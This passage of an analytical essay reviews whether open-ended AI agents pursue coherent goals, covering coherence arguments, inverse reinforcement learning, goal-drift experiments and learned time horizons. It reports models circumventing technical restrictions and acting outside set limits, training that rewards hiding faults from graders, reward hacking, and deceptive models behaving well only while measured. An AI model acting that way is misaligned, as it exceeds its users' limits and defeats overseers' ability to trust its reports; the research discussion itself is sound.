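*The Number Choosing Game* concludes that no perfectly rational agent could exist in its hypothetical world, because whatever number an agent names, another could name a larger one. A commenter replies that some problems have no solution, just as some optimisation problems have no maximum, and that the right response is to recognise this and move on. This is a good answer to the question of which number is best, but as the post's author replies, the agent still has to name a number.

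Arntzenius and colleagues suggest ranking the options instead of looking for the best. Asking for two years of life is better than asking for one, and three is better than two. They compare the remaining choice to that of a donkey that stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and will go to one rather than starve. The comparison fits only partly, because the donkey loses nothing by choosing either bale, while an agent that asks for a thousand years could have had a million.

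A ranking rules out waiting forever, since that ranks below acting on any date, but it doesn't determine when the agent should act. An agent that makes one choice at a time also can't tell how to rank "wait" until it knows when it will stop waiting.

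## Whether agents without an end point must pursue coherent goals

An agent with a consistent ranking of outcomes can at least rule out waiting forever, but some agents might not have such a ranking. According to *coherence arguments*, a capable agent must have one, because otherwise it will sometimes throw away things it values.

### A cycle of losing trades

Suppose an agent holds a red token and 100 coins. It prefers green tokens to red ones, blue to green, and red to blue, and will pay one coin to swap a token for one it prefers. A trader offers it green for red, then blue for green, then red for blue. After three trades, the agent has a red token again and 97 coins. Refusing every trade would have left it with the same token and 100 coins, which is surely better. If the trader keeps going, the agent will run out of coins after 100 trades.

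Similar examples with gambles support the other VNM axioms, and an agent that satisfies them all acts as if it maximised expected utility. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) describes how people apply this to AI. If people could spot such losses in an agent much more intelligent than they are, the agent could spot them too, and it would stop making them unless the fix took more resources than it saved. The agent should therefore look to people like an expected utility maximiser, which many researchers think is dangerous.

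Each trade gives the agent a token it likes better at a price it is willing to pay, so no single trade is a mistake by its own preferences. The loss appears only when someone compares the agent's position after the third trade with its position before the first. The argument therefore assumes that the agent's holdings count at some later moment, and that a red token at that moment is as good as a red token at the start, however the agent got it. An agent with no end point has no last moment for this comparison, so whoever makes the argument has to choose when to make it.

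### A goal to fit any behaviour

Shah rejects the step from coherence to goals, because every policy maximises some utility. Take any policy that picks a definite action after each history, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, the maximum possible. The token trader fits this pattern too, since it may have wanted to go round in a circle and considered three coins a fair price. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up in the same place with less money, but the airline hasn't cheated them.

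By this standard, a robot that only twitches is coherent, and so is an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither has a goal in the ordinary sense. Shah adds that such an agent could be intelligent, since it might predict the world very well without ever using its predictions to choose an action. Shah accepts that nobody would want to build one, but that is a fact about AI developers and doesn't follow from any theorem about rational choice.

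Readers of the post noticed that the construction can fail if a run can end. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at the first step, and to sweep the floor at every later step if it is still running. Switching off scores 1 and ends the run. Staying on scores 0 at the first step, but in a run of ten steps the robot can then sweep nine times and score 9. An agent that maximised U would therefore depart from the policy that U was supposed to explain. Giving the agent 0 at every step after its first departure fixes this.

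If runs never end, whether the original version is enough depends on how the agent adds up its scores. Following the policy scores 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ below 1, a single departure after t steps lowers the total by γᵗ, so following the policy is best. Under average reward, a single departure doesn't change the average, and the original U gives the policy the same score as one that departs from it a million times. The repaired version scores the policy higher, because one departure lowers the average from 1 to 0.

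### States, histories and end dates

According to Grace, the AI researcher Richard Ngo also agrees with Shah. The disagreement with defenders of coherence arguments depends largely on whether an agent's preferences rank *states*, meaning snapshots of the world at one moment, or whole histories. If the token trader ranks states, it has paid three coins to get back to where it was, but if it ranks histories, it may prefer the ones with more swaps.

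The argument would work if only preferences over states were allowed, but that restriction would exclude many sensible goals. For example, someone may want a lighthouse to stay lit every night for a century. We can't determine whether it did from the state of the world at the end of the century alone, since the logs may be lost or forged. Similarly, people who care about keeping promises care about how a result came about.

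Even when an agent has preferences over states, it is hard to show that its choices have led it back to an earlier state. After three trades, the token trader is slightly older, remembers the trades and lives in a slightly different world, so it hasn't strictly returned to the same state. Most people would ignore those differences, but no axiom requires an agent to ignore them. An agent that is indifferent between all states can also do anything without being incoherent. And if the observer doesn't know what the agent believes, any finite stretch of behaviour can be justified by some sufficiently strange belief.

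The table shows what a cycle of three trades costs under different ways of counting, assuming the agent earns enough coins to keep trading.

| What counts | Cost of a cycle |
|---|---|
| Coins held on a set final date | 3 |
| Any utility over whole histories | nothing, if the agent likes such cycles |
| Coins spent at each step, discounted, no end | 1 + γ + γ² for a cycle that starts now |
| Average reward, no end | nothing for any finite number of cycles |

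The argument against paying to trade in cycles is strongest when there is a final date. If only final holdings count, every such cycle is a waste, and an agent that wants as many coins as possible should refuse the trades. The argument rules out only wasting something that counts at the end, so the agent may still twitch or swap tokens free of charge until that date.

An agent judged by average reward loses by trading in a circle only if it spends a lasting share of its time doing so. If it trades in a circle forever, it loses one coin per step. Seeing it pay for nothing a thousand times would not prove that it was incoherent, because it might later stop.

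### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function, but thinks we can still learn something from coherence about how AI will behave. Coherence arguments can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out.

An agent can also look coherent from outside without being coherent inside. Grace imagines two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither partner will let the other drive off. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably leave when the couple resolves the argument. Likewise, a twitching robot may have preferences that its twitching doesn't serve. If it can notice this and change itself, its behaviour will change, even though an outsider could have invented a utility function that made the twitching look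 coherent.

In another of Grace's examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user pays $6 for something no better than the original membership. The assistant may have wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it just wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, by its own standards it has a reason to change.

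Grace describes three ways pressure toward coherence could act. An agent may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. Reform would probably leave an agent close to where it started. If it has been treating a red ball as worth anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of red and blue. It would then waste less and push more consistently in one direction, so it would look more goal-directed.

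This is a plausible guess about which changes are likely, and Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture. An agent with nothing resembling preferences might have no internal pressure to change, although its makers could still have reasons to change it.

Defenders of coherence arguments also point to training, which can supply the end point that the agent lacks. Reinforcement learning often grades the outcome of each episode, so an agent that gives up resources to return to where it started gets a lower grade and learns to stop. This also answers the example of the twitching robot. Training is unlikely to reward one exact sequence of twitches over another, and histories count as different outcomes only if some training or selection process would respond to the difference. This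 rules out Shah's utility function, which depends on differences that no such process would detect.

The reply that appeals to training is convincing, but it makes the conclusion depend on how people train AI, as Shah said it would have to. It also applies only to losses that affect the grade. If an agent borrows money to finish a task and the repayment falls due after the episode, training doesn't discourage the loan. A grader that checks only whether a program works won't penalise an agent for undoing and redoing its changes several times first. Researchers therefore need to measure how coherent trained models are.

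### Caring only about the next few seconds

Participants in a forum discussion disagreed about whether an agent that cares only about the next five seconds is irrational, but they turned out to have different agents in mind. One agent has a fixed horizon and cares about nothing once its five seconds are over. The other has a receding horizon, so it always cares about the next five seconds.

The fixed horizon is unusual but not irrational. People also have goals that expire, such as catching the 8:15 train. The receding horizon fails Lattimore and Hutter's test for time consistency and can also lead an agent to make losing trades.

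Suppose each agent owns a ticket that will pay 10 coins at second 7, and counts coins when it receives or spends them. At second 0, neither agent gives the payment any weight, so both sell the ticket for 1 coin. At second 3, the agent with the receding horizon counts everything up to second 8, so it buys the ticket back for 9 coins. It now has the same ticket and 8 fewer coins. This is a loss even by its original standard, because it spent the 9 coins within the first five seconds. The agent with the fixed horizon keeps its 1 coin and never buys the ticket back.

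Here the agent's preferences are consistent at each moment but form a cycle over time. If the agent foresaw the second trade, it would refuse the first and avoid the loss. A receding horizon therefore makes such losses possible but not inevitable. The agent with the fixed horizon avoids them only if it knows how much time has passed.

### Reading goals from behaviour

Even if an agent without an end point has a coherent goal, an observer may be unable to tell what it is. Suppose an agent passes up a reward of 1 at each of 100 steps to gather fuel, and the observer knows that no reward exceeds 1,000. With γ = 0.9, the rewards it passes up are worth about 10 today. Even an endless stream of 1,000s starting at step 100 would be worth only 0.27 today, so the agent must get something out of gathering fuel during those 100 steps. With γ = 0.999, a single reward of 106 at step 100 would be enough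 to explain the behaviour, and the observer couldn't tell whether the agent wants to heat a house or burn one down. If the agent doesn't discount at all, the reward could come after any delay.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. An algorithm for this needs assumptions about how the agent turns rewards into actions, usually including a known discount factor, γ. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in almost any environment, γ must be exactly right to guarantee that the inferred rewards favour the same policies as the true ones. They presumed that a small error in γ would do only a little harm.

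Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the discount factor γ used to infer an agent's rewards is wrong, however slightly, there are cases in which the inferred reward function is at least that far from the true one.

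A numerical example shows why. An agent can go straight to its destination for a reward of 1, or take a two-step detour. The detour brings 0 and then 2 under one set of rewards, and 90 and then −98 under another. The table gives the value of each route at the start.

| Route | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight there | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detour, rewards of 0 and 2 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Detour, rewards of 90 and −98 | 1.80 | 0.82 |

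With γ = 0.90, both sets of rewards give the detour the same value, so no amount of observation could distinguish them. With γ = 0.91, the best route differs between them. The second set is the first with 0.9x added to the reward for the detour's first step and x subtracted from the reward for its second, where x = 100 in this example. These changes cancel out only at γ = 0.90. At any other γ, a large enough x can make the difference in the detour's value arbitrarily large.

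Agents that don't discount at a constant rate raise the same difficulty. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* covers hyperbolic discounting and receding horizons in tasks that always end. Even unlimited observation of such an agent generally leaves its rewards too uncertain to determine what it would do under a different discount function. So if people discount hyperbolically, an AI assistant that learns what they want by watching them and plans with a constant γ may fit their behaviour perfectly and still choose things they don't want.

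In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out that inferring the discount factor γ along with the rewards leaves even more combinations that fit the behaviour. Fixing γ at a wrong value can be worse, because the algorithm may then find a single set of rewards that reproduces the behaviour exactly but is false. They had more success with several experts who have the same rewards but differ in patience, such as doctors who take patients off ventilators at different speeds. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors could explain all the experts' behaviour at once, so they could often recover both the discount factors and the rewards. This helps less with a single AI agent, unless an observer can find others with the same goal and a different γ.

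*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes a way to learn the rewards and the horizon together, but the aim is to imitate an expert from few demonstrations. With so little data, a shorter horizon produces rewards that work better in unfamiliar situations. A horizon chosen for this reason isn't evidence of how patient the expert is.

### Preferring simple goals

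Rewards of 90 and −98 look contrived, as does a utility that merely lists what the agent does, so one could reply that an observer should prefer simple goals. Skalse and Abate allow for this in both of their papers. Their results concern the worst case, and an observer who knows that the true rewards are simple may be able to rule out the problematic alternatives. For example, they note that if only one transition between states brings any reward, a wrong γ does no harm, because γ doesn't affect which policy is best.

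Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the preference for simplicity into a calculation. They compare explaining a system's behaviour as that of an *agent*, which pursues a goal with occasional mistakes, with explaining it as that of a *device*, which reacts to its inputs by fixed rules. They give each explanation a starting probability of one half and update it by Bayes' rule as the system acts. In the general version of the method, shorter descriptions get more weight. For example, the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of numbers when described as a device, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. Shah's utility has no such advantage, since writing it down means writing down the whole policy. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally short.

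Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a figure moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. The figure could be described either as an agent trying to reach a particular balloon or as a device that reacted only to its last move and whatever was in front of it.

| Behaviour | Probability that the figure is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | less than 0.001 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | less than 0.001 |
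| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 0.999 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | more than 0.999 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | more than 0.999 |

These answers agree with common sense, but they depend on what the experimenters allowed as a goal. They didn't allow running in circles, so the figure that did so had to be classified as a device. The last result also required a version of the method in which agents sometimes change their goals. Without that assumption, the device explanation fitted better.

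The observer in this experiment also doesn't need to know the agent's discount factor, γ. Each goal gives a reward only for reaching one balloon, so the shortest route is best for every γ between 0 and 1. If there were small rewards nearby and larger ones further away, the observer would have to guess the discount factor as well as the goal.

Simplicity also doesn't help distinguish between equally simple goals that have called for the same behaviour so far. In the run in which the figure changed its mind, it entered a corridor at about step 10. By then it was clearly not heading for the magenta balloon, but the calculation couldn't identify which of the other three it was after until the routes separated. Gathering money, fuel or computing power similarly serves many simple goals, and an agent with no end point can keep gathering them indefinitely without revealing which goal it has.

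## What long-running language model agents do

Long runs give an observer more behaviour to judge an agent by, but they can show several different things. Suppose someone asks ten copies of an agent to each run an identical shop for a year. *Persistence* means that a copy keeps working instead of stopping early. *Consistency across runs* means that the ten copies behave alike. A *stable goal* means that each copy is trying to achieve the same thing in December as in January.

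Agents can have some of these properties without the others. All ten copies might close their shops after a week, which is consistent but not persistent. Each might work all year but start a new project every month. Or each might pursue one goal all year, but a different goal from the other copies.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the same wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave models the same task many times and split the average error into two parts:

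error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error incoherence*. It ranges from 0, when every run gives the same answer, to 1, when the answers vary but their average is right.

For example, if a question has four options and A is correct, the correct pattern is a 1 for A and a 0 for each of the others. An answer is written the same way, with a 1 for the chosen option, and its error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct pattern. A wrong answer has an error of 2 because it differs in two places, at A and at the chosen option.

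| Answers in 30 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D ten times each | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A and B 15 times each | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A 15 times; B, C and D five times each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A model that alternates between A and B makes the same mistake whenever it errs, but half of its error still counts as variance. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the mistakes differ from each other. (The main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of the split, which Hägele and colleagues say shows the same patterns.)

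The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about safety-related attitudes such as self-preservation, and 500 software problems. The coding agents had at most an hour and 250 messages per problem. Their scores depended only on which tests the finished program passed, so different programs that failed the same tests counted as one consistent mistake.

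### Length, difficulty, budget and size

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average and found that error incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting. In coding, it rose with the number of actions.

Models also reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The longer runs had much higher error incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate.

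*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this result. A short argument may be able to make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long one can do this for more answers. The extra variety in answers would then come from the question and reveal little about the model.

The experiments with reasoning budgets, which let a model think for longer before it answers, also suggest that length itself isn't the cause. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps having trouble with a task makes a model's run longer and its outcome less predictable. But developers don't publish how the budgets work, and Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger ones help models notice and correct errors.

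Averaging several answers reduced variance more reliably. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging ten answers from the model in the table's last row would cut its error incoherence from 0.67 to 0.17. An agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo one before making the next.

The effect of model size is less clear. Among Qwen3 models, error incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger networks made smaller errors overall, but bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

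### From variable errors to missing goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will probably fail in inconsistent ways "that do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". In a blog post about the work, they compare such failures to industrial accidents.

RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, disputes this inference in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. A very capable model might have a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error would be variance, but this wouldn't show that it had no goals of its own. RobertM adds that a deceptive model could behave well whenever people were measuring it, so its few errors would look random.

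More mistakes don't automatically raise variance's share of the error. In the table, the model that is never right but spreads its answers evenly has a lower error incoherence than the one that is right half the time. A commenter on the critique was therefore wrong to call the effect of task length trivial on the grounds that harder tasks produce more mistakes.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for sloppy passages in the blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He argued that it is much better for a model's error to be nearly all variance, because any goal the model pursued against its training would then differ between copies and over time. A deceptive model's errors would appear as bias, he argued, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people didn't want. He described the relationship between model size and error incoherence as complex,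 but called the effect of task length "extremely robust".

Sohl-Dickstein is right about a deceptive model that misbehaves during the test. One that waits until afterwards makes no error that the test can detect, so it adds nothing to bias or variance. The claim about time also goes further than the measurements, which compare the outcomes of separate runs. In the shop example, ten copies that each pursued a different goal all year would produce highly variable results. Another reply from the paper's team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that they hadn't studied whether errors within a single run are consistent with each other. (Coherence arguments concern something else again, namely whether one agent's choices fit a single ranking.)

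A consistent error also does not require a goal, since a model that has learned a wrong fact may give the same wrong answer every time. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about consistency across runs, but very little about persistence or stable goals.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that look much more purposeful. They involved an internal model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, in one case for an hour. While pursuing its tasks, it sometimes got around technical restrictions and acted outside the limits people had set.

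OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. An agent that forgets its task will probably do little harm, but one that remembers the task and forgets the limits on how to do it may do a lot. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a venue for no more than £500. If the agent forgets the limit, its persistence makes the lapse worse, because it will keep trying until it finds a venue, even one that costs more than £500.

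OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions better, and reports that the model then followed its users' wishes for longer. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run, because a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to a result that nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI reran a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no further serious cases.

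OpenAI's account is strong evidence of persistence, because the company could compare the model with earlier ones that gave up. It describes incidents without giving their frequency, so it can't show how consistent the behaviour was across runs. OpenAI notes that the model wouldn't necessarily repeat an unwanted action even in a reconstruction of the same situation. The model kept to an objective within a run, but the objective came from the people who gave it the task.

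Anthropic similarly reports that its monitoring of internal use of Claude Opus 5 found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. The model made these attempts to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. That rate is less reassuring for long runs, because if attempts occurred independently in 0.01% of responses, a run of 1,000 responses would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

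These reports don't contradict the measurements of Hägele and colleagues. People watching for broken rules notice a determined attempt to get around one more readily than a muddled run that achieves nothing, so published incidents probably overstate how purposeful failures are. Hägele and colleagues also tested older models on much shorter tasks. They warn that as models improve, errors may come mostly from badly specified training objectives. A model that has learned to finish tasks at the expense of other instructions would fit that warning.

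### Drift from an assigned goal

Researchers can test for a stable goal more directly by assigning one and checking whether the agent keeps to it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then traded for several simulated quarters while receiving news stories and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but no instruction to switch.

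The drift score measures how much the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal falls compared with a run without such pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Each result is an average over 20 pairs of runs. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits ended with scores of 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions ended with scores of 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that this was its only goal greatly reduced the drift.

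In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits for up to 64 quarters before switching to reducing emissions, which the profits were meant to support. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, some of which exceeded 90,000 tokens, but the model sometimes failed to sell all of its old shares. All four models drifted more in what they failed to sell than in what they bought.

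The growing distance from the instructions during a long run seems to explain only some of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

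If so, an agent can pass the pressure test without a stable goal, just by repeating what it did at the start. A better test would require the agent to change its behaviour to keep to its goal.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran several such tests on newer models, with ten runs per experiment. In one, a newer model took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. In another, they changed the goal in the original instructions partway through without announcing it.

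| Test | What following the instructions requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 quarters of pressure | carrying on as before | almost no drift in any of the newer models |
| Takeover from an agent that has drifted | reversing course | only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently |
| Temporary goal for 32 quarters | reversing course | most newer models drifted little; Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted more |
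| Goal changed after 15 quarters | reversing course | GPT and Gemini models switched; Qwen3, and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, carried on with the old goal |

Qwen3 seemed to keep its goal perfectly under pressure, but it also kept its old goal after the instructions changed. In the takeover test, it continued another agent's mistakes. A tendency to continue whatever is already in its context would explain all three results.

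Some of the apparent drift may come from misunderstanding the instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered reliably only when the instructions stated that the whole budget, including money already invested, had to serve the goal. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, the newer models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first, than in the portfolio task. Menon and colleagues think that sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio.

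Agents can also drift more readily in one direction than another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that three models readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. Violations tended to increase over time, especially under pressure. This asymmetry is hard to explain by agents copying their earlier behaviour. The models seem to have learned priorities in training that compete with the assigned goal, and an agent may drift from its instructions because those priorities are stable.

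Both trading studies tested only goals that came from the instructions, so they can't show whether a model keeps to a goal it acquired in training. Their runs were also short compared with the longest tests. *The Horizon Gap* distinguishes goal drift from the errors that build up while an agent carries out a task. It describes runs of more than 20 million tokens on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into an unproductive loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to how full the context window was. Average profit would hide them, so testing persistence over such lengths requires many runs of the same task.

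### Agents with nothing to do

An assigned task makes it hard to tell whether an agent has any goals of its own. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task and told them they could do what they wanted. Each agent could store notes and message a human operator, but could not act on anything else. After each response, the software restarted the agent with its earlier messages and thoughts. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run.

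The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent running OpenAI's o3 read about ant colonies, designed an algorithm based on them, wrote a program to test it and looked for bugs. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself, for instance by trying to predict its own next action. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy. Grok 4 did something different in each run. If each run had fallen into one of the patterns at random, with equal chances, the probability of three or more models showing the same pattern in all their runs would have been about 2%. The differences between models are therefore probably real, even with so few runs. Szeider thinks they reflect training data and design.

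The agents were consistent in their type of activity but not in their particular goals. One GPT-5 agent repeatedly refined a design, while another built a system for organising knowledge. The experiment can't show whether the agents would have continued by themselves, because the software restarted them either way. They also weren't entirely free of a task, since their instructions called them agents "designed for continuous exploration" and said they had to choose what to explore.

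No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. This is mild evidence against a general drive to gain resources or keep running. But ten cycles is a short time, and the agents had few means of pursuing either.

Anthropic has run a similar test by letting two copies of a model talk to each other. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which found a strong pull towards consciousness and spiritual themes that nobody had intentionally trained. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, an Anthropic researcher recalls that basically every conversation moved from philosophy to gratitude and then to something like spiritual bliss.

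Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* gives a simpler explanation for the similarity of these conversations than a shared goal. Small biases accumulate when a model repeatedly responds to its own output. If each turn strengthened a slight leaning by a tenth, 30 turns would make it about 17 times as strong. The two copies could then reach the same state every time without either of them aiming for it.

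In open-ended conversations with themselves, later Claude models tend to discuss different topics from earlier ones. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests that Anthropic published in April 2026, covers 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (35%). For Opus 4.6 it was whether the model was merely performing (46%), and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (50%). *Section 7*, from the same set of notes, reports that the most common topic for Claude Mythos Preview was uncertainty (50%). More than half of that model's conversations ended in circular discussion.

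Letting the models end the conversation is a better test of whether they were pursuing the blissful state. When they could stop at any time, they did so after about seven turns, according to the report that Nautilus quotes. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before reaching the spiritual stage. An agent that wanted to reach that stage would have had reason to continue, so the long conversations probably reached it because the models had no way to stop.

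## The time preferences that language models learn

People who give a language model a task rarely say how much a result next year should count compared with one today. If the model has a preference about this, it learned that preference in training, either from human text or from the rewards that developers use in later stages.

### What an episode rewards

When developers train a model to solve mathematics or programming problems, an episode can be a single attempt at one problem. The model writes its reasoning token by token and then gives an answer. A checking program awards 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without discounting, the expected return is the model's chance of answering correctly. An answer earns the same return whether the model used 100 tokens or 10,000, and nothing that happens after the answer affects that return.

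Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with a γ below 1 instead. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and its correct answers take L steps on average. If γ is very close to 1, its expected return is approximately

p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)]

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell optimal policy has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, gives the shortest correct answers.

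With a lower discount factor γ, the model may earn more discounted reward by giving up some accuracy. For example, it might reason for 1,000 tokens and be right 80% of the time, rather than reason for 5,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time.

| γ | Effective horizon | Return from 1,000 tokens | Return from 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 tokens | 0.79 | 0.86 |
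| 0.9999 | 10,000 tokens | 0.72 | 0.55 |

The shorter option is better when γ is below about 0.99997. Like other Blackwell thresholds, this one depends on the problem, so a γ that preserves accuracy on one set of questions may reduce it on another.

In experiments on several sets of mathematics problems, Ayoub and colleagues found that discounting substantially shortened the reasoning, while accuracy matched that of undiscounted training. They discounted only the reward for a correct answer, and based the discount only on the number of reasoning tokens, so the model gained nothing by shortening the answer itself. They also gave the discounted models more attempts per problem, so that both kinds of training processed a similar number of tokens.

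A model trained like this has learned to be brief, which is different from preferring money now to money later, because the steps discounted by γ are the model's own tokens. For example, the model could recommend a pension in a very short answer.

### Goals that outlast the episode

Rewards stop at the end of an episode, but a model may learn goals that extend beyond it. Suppose two models train on week-long programming projects that are scored on Friday. The first model's goal is to get the highest possible score that day. The second model's goal will take ten years to achieve, and it predicts that a high score will lead its developers to deploy it unchanged. Both models try to score well, so training rewards them equally.

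Rohin Shah, who wrote the 2018 critique of coherence arguments and now leads alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind, expects something closer to the first model. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah argued that developers won't run reinforcement learning on year-long episodes and may stop at a week or a month. Shah's default prediction is therefore a model that seeks reward within that time, including by cheating on the scoring. Shah considers this very different from having a goal ambitious enough to make taking over the world worthwhile, which seems to need a much longer horizon.

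Shah was responding to an argument that the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, credits to the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. They worry that inaccurate feedback from developers will accidentally teach AI systems to deceive people. For instance, if a grader can't tell a working program from one that only looks finished, training rewards the model for hiding the faults. Shah agrees that this could easily happen and may even be likely. But a model that learns to deceive on short tasks has learned to deceive for a short-term gain. Shah knows of no argument that rules out the model carrying the habit over to long tasks, and so considers this plausible, but doesn't expect it by default.

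The disagreement is therefore about how a model extends what it has learned to situations that training didn't cover. One reason to expect longer horizons is that most goals have no end date. Training a model to make a program work gives it no reason to add "until Friday" to the goal, and a model that learned the goal without an end date would still pursue it on Monday. Pardo's hopping robot shows that short episodes don't always produce short-sighted behaviour, although the researchers had deliberately added an estimate of later rewards.

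One reason to support Shah's view is that training discourages patience whenever patience lowers reward. If a model spends an hour tidying code for next year's programmers and scores lower as a result, training makes it less likely to do so again. A concern for the distant future can survive only if it reduces reward very little during training, or if the model understands that scoring well now will help it later. The model with the ten-year goal meets the second condition, but to do so it needs to know a good deal about its own situation.

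Shah's default is therefore reasonable for a model that has learned mainly from the rewards of short episodes. It is less convincing for a model that already had long-term goals, perhaps copied from human text, before reinforcement learning began. The argument also weakens if developers start training on much longer runs.

The behaviour of current models doesn't settle the question. Shah thinks most reported examples of scheming look like a model playing a science-fiction villain or protecting values that may well be good. But Shah doesn't find current models' good behaviour very reassuring either, because the most concerning problems would arise with systems too capable for people to follow.

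### How selection can create patience

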